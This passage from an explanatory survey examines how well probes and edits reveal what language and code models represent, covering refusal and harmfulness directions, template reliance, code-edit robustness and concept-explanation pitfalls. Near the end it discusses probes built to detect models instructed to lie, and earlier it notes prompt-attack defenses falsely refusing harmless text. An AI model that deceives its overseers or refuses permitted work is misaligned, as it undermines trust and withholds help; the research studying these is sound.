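The refusal direction led to "No" whatever the right answer was, as one would expect if it mainly produces words of refusal. The harmfulness direction changed the answer about harm. Zhao and colleagues report that the two directions were nearly perpendicular in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1.

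This is good evidence that the models had a representation of harm that affected their answers and differed from refusal. It doesn't show how well that representation withstands rewording. Testing that would require measuring all four cells of the crossed design along the harmfulness direction.

Later work shows that refusals are a poor guide to what a model distinguishes. Fine-tuning a chatbot, or training it further on new data, can weaken its refusals even if the data is harmless. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes for harmfulness on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.9987 in every version, even in those that answered most of the harmful requests.

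At the last token of the prompt, by contrast, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original value in versions with clearly weaker refusals, compared with 87% in the other versions. As a control, the researchers used probes for the length of a request, and their separation fell to 58% and 72%, respectively. Fine-tuning therefore seems to change this position in general, but the harm signal followed the refusals more closely.

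However, Cao and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and their harmless ones from Alpaca and a similar collection. Wang and colleagues showed that counts of individual words separate such collections very well, so the signal that survived fine-tuning may partly reflect vocabulary. The result also held for requests of matched length and for requests from other sources, though the probes were weaker on the latter from the start. Matching the vocabulary of the two classes would be a stricter test. Cao and colleagues also note that their probes measure only what the model encodes.

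### Do meaning and grammar occupy different directions?

The same question arises for sentences unrelated to harm. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also used paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change the wording.

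The researchers compared two sets of sentences by checking whether sentences that are neighbours in one set have partners that are neighbours in the other. Their measure is 0 if the two sets are unrelated and 1 if the nearest neighbours always match. Sentences with the same grammar scored above 0.7 in every layer when they kept the token order. Paraphrases had low similarity in the early layers and high similarity in the middle ones.

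The researchers then averaged the activations of many sentences with the same grammar to get a vector for the grammar, since the different meanings should roughly cancel out. To get a vector for a sentence's meaning, they averaged the activations of its translations into six languages. Removing the meaning vector hardly changed the similarity between sentences with the same grammar, but removing the grammar vector had a larger effect on the similarity between paraphrases. The two kinds of information are therefore only partly separable, and deleting grammar may delete some of the meaning too. Acevedo and colleagues didn't test whether the removals changed what the model wrote, so the results only concern how it encodes sentences.

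Some evidence about behaviour comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) summarises work by Sofroniew and colleagues on 171 emotion concepts in this model. The researchers derived the vectors for these concepts from stories about each emotion. The vectors also applied in other contexts, and adding them to the model's activations changed its behaviour.

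### Sentence templates as a clue to the subject

Wording can also affect which question a model answers. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?". The model gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has a similar grammatical form but makes no sense. The answer could come from the sentence's form or from a strong association between Paris and France.

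To study such effects under controlled conditions, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples about places, people, organisations and creative works. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a film's genre, had its own template. They then tested the models on each fact in its own template and in one from another subject area, and varied the words in both. The table shows the accuracy of the largest instruction-tuned model.

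| Version of the template | Own subject area | Other subject area |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with different grammar | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The rows for synonyms and antonyms cover every combination of meaning and template. Using the right template instead of a foreign one raised accuracy by 0.44 on average. Using synonyms instead of antonyms lowered it by 0.07, and the interaction between template and meaning was 0.14. In the two smaller models, the template effect was between 0.44 and 0.50, and the effect of meaning was close to zero.

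The link between templates and subjects was useful to the models in this experiment, although Shaib and colleagues call it spurious. The researchers wrote every template as a neutral statement that one thing is related to another, so that the words wouldn't give away the subject. If a statement about a person doesn't specify whether it concerns their birthplace or their occupation, the template is the best available clue. The experiment shows that models can learn such a link, but not that they rely on it rather than on the meaning when the meaning is clear.

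The row with random words also doesn't fit the idea that the models recognised the sequence of parts of speech, because accuracy fell to 0.13 even though that sequence stayed the same. Perhaps the models recognised particular words instead. In the Paris example, the antonym version, "Where is Paris undefined?", keeps three of the original four words, while the random version keeps only "Paris".

Shaib and colleagues then tested models on two tasks from FlanV2, a public collection of instructions. One task was to classify the sentiment of tweets, and the other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These are the accuracies with synonyms:

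| Model | Sentiment, own template | Sentiment, other template | Inference, own template | Inference, other template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Llama-4-Maverick appears to be an exception, which Shaib and colleagues attribute to memorised answers. But on the sentiment task, its accuracy with antonyms fell from 0.67 to 0.22. Its scores on that task all match simple fractions such as 2/6 and 2/9, which suggests they come from very few prompts.

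The drops in the other models are weak evidence because of how the researchers sorted the templates. For each input, a template counted as the model's own if the model had answered correctly with the original words, and as foreign if it had answered incorrectly. This sorting produces part of the drop by itself. A model that treated synonyms exactly like the original words would score 1 with its own templates and 0 with the others, whatever the reason for its mistakes. Sorting the templates by their use in the training data would avoid this. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that their results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 are speculative, since nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models trained on FlanV2. They didn't test reasoning models.

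### Wording and refusals in newer studies

Wording affects safety behaviour too. *Mood Matters* (2026) tested 16 models from eight families and reports that, in all of them, refusals varied with grammatical form when the meaning stayed the same. Systems that protect models from malicious instructions can also reject harmless text because of its wording. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that inserting a single word or symbol common in attacks increased false refusals by up to 50%, and that placing a harmless task later in the prompt raised its rejection rate from below 10% to as much as 90%. The words of the task are the same in the second case, so "wording" has to include a text's position as well as its vocabulary and grammar.

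Mathematical word problems provide a cleaner test, because rephrasing a problem need not change its correct answer. *Syntactic Blind Spots* (2025) found that language models were more likely to fail on problems with more complex syntax. The pattern was clearest on two collections of word problems and weak on a third, whose phrasing is simpler and more uniform. When problems were restated in simpler syntax, models correctly answered some that they had previously got wrong. However, if researchers restate only the problems that a model got wrong, some answers may improve by chance. Restating the same problems in equally complex syntax would show how much of the improvement comes from the simplification.

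## Do code models respond to what a program does or to how it is written?

Programs are easier than sentences to reword without changing their meaning. People may disagree about whether two sentences mean the same thing, but anyone can run a program before and after an edit and compare the results. For example, renaming the variable "total" to "banana" throughout a function doesn't change the numbers the function returns, and automatic tests can confirm this.

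Even large programs can be rewritten without changing what they do. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), researchers made 14 kinds of edit wherever possible in three Python projects, such as swapping the two branches of a condition or adding code that never runs. All of the roughly 43,000 tests had the same outcome as before. But tests can miss changes that affect only unusual inputs. In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) had to write an extra test for eight of their roughly 400 small programs to catch such changes.

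### How CACP edits a program

*Do Large Code Models Understand Programming Concepts?* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2024) used such edits to test ten models from 2023, including StarCoder, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. Its method, Counterfactual Analysis for Programming Concept Predicates (CACP), changes the program and compares the outputs, whereas CodeQ sorted the tokens behind an output into categories. CACP starts from a programming problem with a known solution. Software edits the solution, checks that it still passes the problem's tests, and cuts off the end of the original and edited solutions at the same place. The model then completes each version, and the tests show whether the finished program works.

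There are four kinds of edit:

- Renaming gives the variables random five-character names or shuffles the existing names among them.
- Flipping an if-else statement negates the condition and exchanges the two branches.
- Swapping changes the order of two statements that don't affect each other.
- Breaking a definition-use chain gives a variable a new name from the point where the program assigns it a second value. For example, if "data" first holds a list and later the sorted list, the sorted list gets a name of its own.

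For a program x and its edited version x′, the mutation effect is

mutation effect = |A(x′) − A(x)|

where A is 1 if the completed program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The average mutation effect is the mean over many programs. Because of the absolute value, gains and losses don't cancel out. This matters in practice. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) reports that changing the wording of prompts had almost no net effect on one benchmark, because the changes fixed about as many solutions as they broke.

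Hooda and colleagues discard problems that the model fails in both versions, since these reveal little about the edit. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems in both versions, 10 only in the original, 5 only after the edit, and 35 in neither. Its accuracy falls from 60% to 55%, but its result changes on 15 of the 65 remaining problems, so the average mutation effect is 23%. For their main results, the researchers kept only problems that the model had solved at least once in the original version. In this example, that would leave 10 changes among 60 problems, an effect of 17%.

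Chance probably adds to these effects. Hooda and colleagues chose settings meant to make the models' answers deterministic, but they averaged over ten completions per problem, and some of their results would be impossible if all ten were alike. For instance, one model has an effect of 7.62% on at most 22 pairs of programs, and no whole number of changed outcomes can produce that percentage. If a model solves a problem half of the time, with or without the edit, its success rates over two sets of ten attempts will differ by about 18 percentage points on average. Running the unedited prompts twice would show how much of each effect is due to chance.

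### A flipped condition

In one problem, the program must find the path with the largest sum from the top to the bottom of a triangle of numbers. The solution works upwards from the bottom row, adding to each number the larger of the two below it. The original prompt, in simplified form, ends with "if left > right:". StarCoder correctly continued with code that adds the left number if this condition is true and the right number otherwise.

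The flipped prompt ends with "if left <= right:", so the completion has to add the right number first, but StarCoder wrote the same completion as before. For a triangle with 2 at the top, 7 and 4 below it, and 1, 3 and 9 in the bottom row, the correct program turns the 7 into 10 and the 4 into 13, and returns 2 + 13 = 15. With StarCoder's completion of the flipped prompt, the 7 becomes 8, the 4 becomes 7, and the result is 2 + 7 = 9. The program finds the smallest sum instead of the largest, so the mutation effect for this problem is 1.

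The table shows StarCoder's average mutation effects on short Python tasks from HumanEval and MBPP and on harder competition problems from CodeContests.

| Edit | What a correct completion has to do | HumanEval and MBPP | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random names | the same steps with the new names | 16.9% | 16.9% |
| Shuffled names | the same steps with the names in their new roles | 19.4% | 21.2% |
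| If-else flip | the two branches in the opposite order | 21.1% | 30.9% |
| Swapped statements | the same steps | 7.5% | 6.4% |
| Broken definition-use chain | the same steps with the new name for the later value | 5.0% | 22.9% |

The 5.0% for broken chains comes from no more than 22 pairs of programs, so the 22.9% from CodeContests, which had up to 277 pairs, is a better estimate. Renaming generally affected larger models less. On the short tasks, for example, the effect of random names was 24.6% for the smallest version of Llama 2 and 14.4% for the largest. The effect of flipped conditions fell less with size, from 25.2% to 20.8%.

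To find out why StarCoder failed on flipped conditions, Hooda and colleagues counted how often each comparison operator appears in its training data.

| Common operator | Its negation | How many times as common | Drop from common to rare | Drop from rare to common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| == | != | 3.9 | 13.2% | 7.4% |
| > | <= | 3.8 | 16.9% | 1.5% |
| < | >= | 2.2 | 5.0% | 0.0% |

In all three pairs, replacing the common operator with the rare one did more damage than the reverse. Three pairs are not much evidence, and programs that use ">" may also differ from programs that use "<=" in other ways. But we would expect this pattern if StarCoder had learned which branch usually follows a familiar condition.

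### Two tests in one score

The average mutation effect combines two tests with opposite requirements. After renaming, the completion should do the same thing as before, so a model that fails this test is too sensitive to form. After a flip, the completion must change. A model that still writes the same branches isn't sensitive enough to meaning.

Suppose one model handles every renaming correctly but fails on 40% of the flips, while another handles every flip correctly but fails on 40% of the renamings. If there are equally many edits of each kind, both models have an average effect of 20%, even though the first needs to be more sensitive to the condition and the second less sensitive to names. Hooda and colleagues report the results for each kind of edit separately, so readers can see this difference, but they interpret every effect as a lack of understanding.

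Even a failed flip can have more than one cause. If StarCoder had ignored the operator, it should have done about equally badly in both directions. The large difference between replacing ">" with "<=" and doing the reverse suggests that it used the operator but handled the common one better, so some of the failures may reflect sensitivity to an unfamiliar form. If the completions before and after the flip are the same, the model probably did not respond to the change in meaning. If the second contains a new mistake, the unusual form may have caused it.

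Saghatchian and colleagues showed five models pairs of Python programs and asked whether both programs always produce the same output. In half of the pairs, all the edits preserved the behaviour, and in the other half exactly one edit changed it. GPT-4.1-nano was right 55.5% of the time, slightly better than chance, but it called almost every pair different. It recognised 99.3% of the pairs that behaved differently and only 11.6% of those that behaved the same. The example in the prompt, whose answer was "no", contributed to this, but without it the model still recognised only 31.2% of the equivalent pairs.

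Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, answered 99.7% of these questions correctly. But most of the edits that changed the behaviour replaced an operator, a logical word or a true/false value. Only one of the edits that preserved the behaviour changed an existing operator, by turning "a > b" into "b < a". A model could therefore get many answers right by looking for changed operators. Mistral-Small-24B judged 94.7% of the pairs correctly, but when the researchers asked which edit had altered the behaviour, it found the edit in only 54.4% of cases. Qwen3-235B found it in 93.5% of cases when told to reason step by step, but in only 43.5% without that instruction.

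### Have the effects shrunk?

Newer studies use different tasks from CACP, so their numbers aren't directly comparable with StarCoder's. They also mostly report the net drop in accuracy, which doesn't show how many problems a model solves only after the edit.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, gave 14 models short Python functions and asked for the output on a given input. In one version, they replaced the names in the code with common but irrelevant ones. In another, they made changes such as turning for-loops into while-loops or inserting code with no effect. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

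| Model | Original | Renamed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.9 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 93.9 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 98.4 | 95.8 |

Renaming barely affected Gemini 3 Pro but lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by more than 23 percentage points. Spiess and colleagues call GPT-5.2 brittle, but another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. When they added instructions about data types and errors to the prompt, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the original programs fell to 76.2%, about the same as after renaming.

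The 99% is therefore the unusual result. GPT-5.2 may have memorised answers to the published questions and recalled them only when the whole prompt resembled one in its training data. The runs may also have differed in some unnoticed way, because the researchers used each commercial model's default settings. In either case, the drop doesn't show that GPT-5.2 relies heavily on variable names to work out what a program does.

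Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence, in *When Names Disappear*, that names can trigger memorised answers. They wrote new inputs for programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, and counted how often models gave the output for the old input. GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times when the names were strings of similar-looking characters, and twice when they were misleading. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3.

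But names that are hard to tell apart also make a program harder to follow. On the LiveCodeBench programs, such names lowered the accuracy of four models by 7.5 to 23.8 percentage points. Misleading names, such as "compute_max" for a function that calculates a sum, lowered it by only 0.6 to 5.5 points. If the models had mainly relied on what the names mean, misleading names should have lowered accuracy more. Much of the effect may therefore come from models confusing one variable with another.

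Names matter more when a model has to explain the purpose of a program. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from its original code, but when the names were changed, it described updates to a grid and never mentioned the game. Across a collection of Python classes, renaming lowered the score of its summaries from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100. Renaming removes information that a human reader would also use to work out a program's purpose, so these results don't show that GPT-4o misunderstood what the code does.

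The effects are still considerable when models work as agents, searching and editing whole software projects. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) rewrites the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming tasks, without changing their behaviour. The changes lowered the agents' success rates by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The agents also took more actions, and more than 80% of the additional ones went into exploring the project and finding the relevant code. The paper attributes the drop largely to a loss of familiar cues, but descriptive names would also help a programmer who had never seen the project find the right file.

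At least one strong model now seems only slightly sensitive to names and layout in short functions, but this sensitivity hasn't disappeared in general. None of these studies repeats CACP's completion test, so it is unclear how much less often current models would fail after an if-else flip.

### When the right answer must change

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave models a full set of rules for a small programming language and asked for the final values of a program's variables. In one version of the rules, the text of programs stayed the same but operators exchanged meanings. For example, "+" meant subtraction and "−" meant addition, so 2 + 2 gave 0. In another version, rare symbols from the Caucasian Albanian script replaced the familiar operators and keywords.

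The table shows the percentage of correct answers for programs that people had written, with the rules in one of two notations.

| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B, reasoning step by step | 75 | 56 | 3 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 82 | 71 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84 | 41 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 94 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 94 | 97 |

Llama followed the rules for unfamiliar symbols in more than half of the programs, but almost never succeeded when a familiar symbol had a new meaning, which suggests that it fell back on the usual meanings. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly avoided this problem, but on very long, computer-generated programs, swapped meanings lowered its accuracy from 69% to 26%. Unfamiliar symbols lowered it to 49% on the same programs, so part of the difficulty was applying any unusual rules throughout such long programs.

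The notation of the rules could matter as much as their content. When Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in a second notation, which divides the calculation into smaller steps, QwQ's accuracy with swapped meanings fell from 71% to 7%. Its accuracy with the usual meanings was 98% in both notations.

Almost nobody writes programs in which "+" means subtraction, so these failures don't imply that the models misread ordinary code. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) tested more realistic changes by asking models whether two programs were equivalent. The models had slightly more trouble with edits to the logic, such as flipped conditions, than with renaming or reordering.

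### Keywords and constructs in a small network

A model's output doesn't show whether the model represents a loop or just the word "for". In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) looked for this difference inside a small model trained on Python code. The study covers 106 programming concepts: 43 types of node in the abstract syntax tree, such as loops and import statements, and 63 built-in objects, such as "print" and "list".

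Wilam generated 63,800 short programs, 50 for each pair of a construct and a built-in object. For every program, he recorded 2,048 numbers at the last token in each of the model's eight layers. He calls each number a neuron. A neuron belongs to a construct if it is active in enough of the programs containing that construct, whichever built-in object appears with it.

He then wrote programs that contain a keyword but not the construct it normally introduces. For "break", these include a comment with the word "break" and a variable named "breakdown_count". If A is the set of neurons that belong to the real construct and B is the set that respond to the bare keyword, there are three groups:

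- concept-only neurons, in A but not in B
- shared neurons, in both
- token-only neurons, in B but not in A

The main result is the share of A that is concept-only. This table shows that share for the sixth layer, first counting any neuron with more than minimal activity and then only strongly active ones.

| Group | All active neurons | Strongly active neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Six single-statement constructs, such as "break" and "import" | 30.4% | 62.5% |
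| Eighteen other constructs with keywords, such as "for" and "if" | 9.0% | 58.2% |
| Built-in objects with keywords | 3.0% | 0% |

The network therefore seems to distinguish some constructs from their keywords. But the 62.5% is only 10 of 16 neurons across all six constructs. With the lower threshold, most neurons that belong to a construct also respond to its keyword.

Some concept-only neurons may also respond to something other than the construct. Wilam recorded only the last token, and programs with a "break" statement could tend to end differently from programs with "break" in a comment or a string. Wilam also describes the 1,276 pairs as every combination of a construct and an object, but 43 × 63 is 2,709. If the study covered fewer than half of the combinations, the neurons it assigns to a construct have passed a weaker test than the description suggests.

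A "concept-only" neuron distinguishes a grammatical construct from a word, which is different from recognising what a program does. The six single-statement constructs had similar sets of these neurons, although "break" and "import" do quite different things. Wilam concludes that the network groups constructs by their computational structure rather than their meaning. The six constructs share a feature of form, since none of them needs an indented block of code.

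The percentages are unlikely to carry over to larger models. In this network, most neurons are exactly zero for any given input, so there is a clear difference between active and inactive neurons. In an ordinary dense network, nearly every neuron has some activity, so the results would depend much more on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. Wilam also didn't switch any neurons off to see whether the output changed. The comparison between real constructs and bare keywords should still be useful for other models.

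### What larger networks encode

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) studied five dense models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, using a property closer to program behaviour, the role each variable plays. A "stepper", for example, goes through a predictable series of values, while a "gatherer" adds up values from the data. Both may use "+=", so the operator isn't enough to tell them apart.

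The researchers trained probes to detect these roles and tested them on 1,698 pairs of programs, each consisting of an original and a version edited to remove a variable's role. The probes scored the original higher in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for a classifier given only the text of the code. Renaming the variables lowered the probes' AUROC by no more than 0.017, so the activations contained information about roles that didn't depend on the variables' names.

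However, the probes still assigned the old role to 68% to 71% of the edited variables, although their scores moved in the right direction. Vasson and colleagues also pushed the activations along directions associated with a role while the models were writing code. This often changed the roles of variables, but it also broke programs. Role changes that left the program working were not clearly more common than when the activations were pushed along random directions, so the experiment doesn't establish that the models rely on the role directions to write correct code.

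Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, trained a linear probe on each layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to predict which syntax-tree node a token belongs to. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers, fell to a low around layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and rose again towards the output. The rise makes sense because a model has to produce grammatical code.

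Yin and colleagues also renamed the variables in programs, checked that the programs still passed their tests, and compared the activations before and after. The activations were most similar in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and stayed highly similar in layers 31 to 43 of Qwen. In the same layers, programs that solve the same problem in different programming languages also had similar activations. They call these "concept layers" because the layers seem to represent what a program does more than how it is written.

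Yin and colleagues report that activations from the concept layers were effective at detecting programs with the same function, without further training. This requires some ability to tell them from programs that do different things, and high similarity would mean little if both kinds looked alike in these layers. The middle layers may still contain the grammar in a form that a linear probe misses.

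In Wilam's small network, by contrast, the concept-only share for single-statement constructs was highest in the sixth of eight layers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the dip in the larger models, because Yin and colleagues tested whether a probe could identify each token's grammatical role from that token's activation, while Wilam counted neurons that, at the end of a program, distinguish a construct from its keyword.

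Yin and colleagues also tested reliance directly by switching off neurons that are especially important for one programming language. In Llama, switching off the 315 neurons selected for Go lowered the success rate on Go problems from 34.8% to 4.3%, but on Python problems only from 46.3% to 44.5%. Switching off 315 random neurons left the Go success rate at 32.9%. The model thus relies on a small set of neurons to write working Go programs, and these neurons matter little when it solves the same problems in Python.

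## How does the choice of concepts change the conclusion?

Before testing a network for concepts, researchers must choose which concepts to include, how to define them, which examples and counterexamples to use, and which layer to examine. Each choice can change the result even though the network stays the same.

### Concepts missing from the list

If a model uses a concept that nobody put on the list, a correlated concept that is on the list can get the credit. In the earlier example with restaurant reviews, the model's predicted rating was

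stars = 1.5 + 2.5 × food + 0.5 × service

where each aspect is 1 if good and 0 if bad. A regression that includes both aspects recovers the 2.5 and the 0.5 exactly. Without food, the coefficient for service becomes

0.5 + 2.5 × d

Here d is the share of reviews with good food among those that praise the service, minus the same share among those that criticise the service.

| Good food when service is good | Good food when service is bad | Effect of service, food included | Effect of service, food omitted |
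|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 80% | 0.5 | −1.0 |

The omission is harmless only if the two aspects are uncorrelated. In the last row, good service even appears to lower the rating.

In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) tested this on CEBaB, the collection of edited restaurant reviews. They hid one or two of the four aspects from a regression that predicts the effects of edits. For a BERT model, the average error was 1.10 with one aspect hidden and 1.29 with two. For Llama 3, the corresponding errors were 0.90 and 0.95.

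To fix this, Gao and Chen add "pseudo-concepts", which contain whatever is in the network's activations that the listed concepts can't predict. This lowered the errors for BERT to 0.99 and 1.02. However, in an ordinary regression, adding a variable that is uncorrelated with the listed ones leaves their coefficients unchanged. In the first row of the table, the pseudo-concept would be the part of food quality that service doesn't predict, and the coefficient for service would still be 2.0. The improvement probably comes from how Gao and Chen estimate an effect. They predict the output for the edited review and subtract the model's actual output for the original. Pseudo-concepts can improve that prediction without correcting the coefficient for service.

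*Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis* (Bahadori and Heckerman, 2020) uses a two-stage regression to remove confounding information from the concepts. The paper reports that the method ranks concepts better and works with incomplete lists of concepts, but the method relies on an assumed causal diagram.

### How much of the output does a list explain?

Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still explain little of what a model does. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore measure how well the model would perform if it had only the listed concepts:

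completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the model's normal accuracy, A_chance is the accuracy of guessing, and A_concepts is the accuracy from the concepts alone. To find A_concepts, the researchers reduce each activation to its scores along the concept vectors, train a small network to turn these scores back into an activation, and pass the rebuilt activation through the rest of the model. If the model is normally 90% accurate, guessing gives 50% and the concepts alone give 80%, the completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75.

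One missing concept can reduce the completeness to zero. Suppose a model answers "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present in half of the inputs, independently of the other. Knowing only one concept is then no better than guessing, so either concept alone has a completeness of 0, while the two together have a completeness of 1. TCAV would miss these concepts too. Strengthening the first concept raises the output if the second is absent and lowers it if the second is present. Each case makes up half of the inputs with the answer "yes", so the TCAV score is about 0.5.

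A high completeness doesn't show that the model uses the listed concepts. The calculation is easy to follow when the concept and the prediction each have only two values, −1 and +1. For this case, *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) shows that the best possible accuracy in recovering the model's predictions h from a concept c is

½ + ½ × Σ |E[h | c = ℓ]| × P(c = ℓ), summed over ℓ = −1 and ℓ = +1

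A model might call a review positive exactly when the food is good. With the 80% and 20% from the first row above, its average prediction is 0.6 for reviews that praise the service and −0.6 for those that criticise it. If there are equally many of each, the formula gives 0.8, so the completeness is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Service therefore predicts the model's output fairly well, even though the model never uses it.

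Long lists can also score well just because they are long. If a list has as many independent random directions as the layer has dimensions, its raw scores contain the entire activation, so they can predict the output perfectly even though the directions don't represent any concept. Random lists of the same length are therefore a useful comparison.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the class

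An explanation such as "this is a bathroom because there is a toilet" suggests that the network first detects the toilet. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) checked whether this is plausible by measuring how easily a classifier can learn each concept. They used average precision, which is high if the classifier ranks images with the concept above the rest, and adjusted it so that rare and common concepts are comparable.

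The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, and 37.5% for the scenes that researchers use those concepts to explain. For a collection of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. One method explained "bathroom" (43.3%) with the concepts "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%), "countertop" (12.6%), "bathtub" (11.1%) and "screen door" (9.6%).

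Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that explanations should only use concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This seems too strict, because the comparison favours the classes. The scene network was trained to recognise scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on features from a network trained for another task, although features from a scene network gave similar results. A toilet may also be hard to find in photographs in general but easy to find in those the network classifies as bathrooms. A concept's low learnability is therefore a good reason to doubt an explanation that uses it, but doesn't show that the explanation is wrong.

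### One name, several definitions

Researchers can define the same concept in different ways. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a scale from 1 to 6. Different participants received different definitions of the same kind of bias. For "linguistic bias", participants applied three definitions, all based on concepts in the research literature, to the same 300 articles. The average rating was 3.77 for the definition about biased word choice, 3.40 for the one about grammar that changes who appears responsible, and 2.97 for the one about demeaning labels.

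Adding explanations and examples to a definition made much less difference than changing what it was about. The choice of definition mattered less for political bias, where the averages differed by at most 0.19.

Four language models that rated the same articles were mostly more sensitive to the definition than people were. For linguistic bias, their largest gaps between definitions were 1.08 to 1.47 points, compared with about 0.8 for people. Researchers increasingly use language models to label data, so a probe for "linguistic bias" could learn to detect something quite different depending on the definition in the labelling prompt. Wessel and colleagues didn't train any probes to test this.

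People who had the same definition also differed by 1.36 points on average when they rated the same article. Collecting more ratings averages out these individual differences, but not a difference caused by the definition.

How software extracts a concept can also matter. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of finding concepts such as blood vessels in photographs of the retina. A model that outlines objects located the concepts more accurately, but a model that combines images and text scored higher on the paper's measure of faithfulness for vessels.

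### Which examples?

Ramaswamy and colleagues used two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same scene classifier. They fitted a regression to find which labelled objects best predict the classifier's outputs. The table shows some of the objects with the largest coefficients.

| Predicted scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink | plaything, road |
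| Corn field | field, plant, sky | tire, sky, dog |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal | microphone, book, paper |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land | tree, tent, sheep |

The classifier was the same in both columns, but the datasets differ in which objects they label and how often those objects appear. Dogs, for example, are in 12.0% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images, so there are many more chances for a regression on Pascal to associate a dog with a field.

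Other methods had the same problem. When the researchers named individual neurons after the objects that activated them, 60 of 123 neurons got very different names from the two datasets. One neuron was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. The two datasets also produced nearly perpendicular concept activation vectors for the same concept, with an average cosine of about 0.08 across 32 concepts, even though the vectors detected their concepts well.

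The low cosine similarity may exaggerate the problem. As we saw with correlated noise, a trained classifier's direction depends on everything else that varies in the data, so two dissimilar vectors can detect the same thing. A more informative test would check whether the two vectors lead to the same conclusion about a class.

Text models have similar problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an experiment by Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people named directions in BERT's activations after looking at the examples that scored highest on each direction. They gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from.

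Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data. This avoids testing the model on unfamiliar images, but the training data also has correlations. If most dogs in the training photographs are on grass, similar examples will show dogs on grass too.

For language models, the instructions used to produce the examples can matter more than what the examples are about. To train a probe to detect lies, researchers need examples of lies, which they can get by instructing a model to lie. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the choice of instruction accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the performance of such probes, while the choice of training data accounted for 2.5%. The paper interprets this to mean that the probes detect the intent to deceive, whatever the lie is about.

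The probes could also be detecting the instruction itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a control in which the inserted responses were neither true nor false, yet probes could still identify which instruction the model had received. High accuracy on examples produced with different instructions therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

### Which counterexamples?

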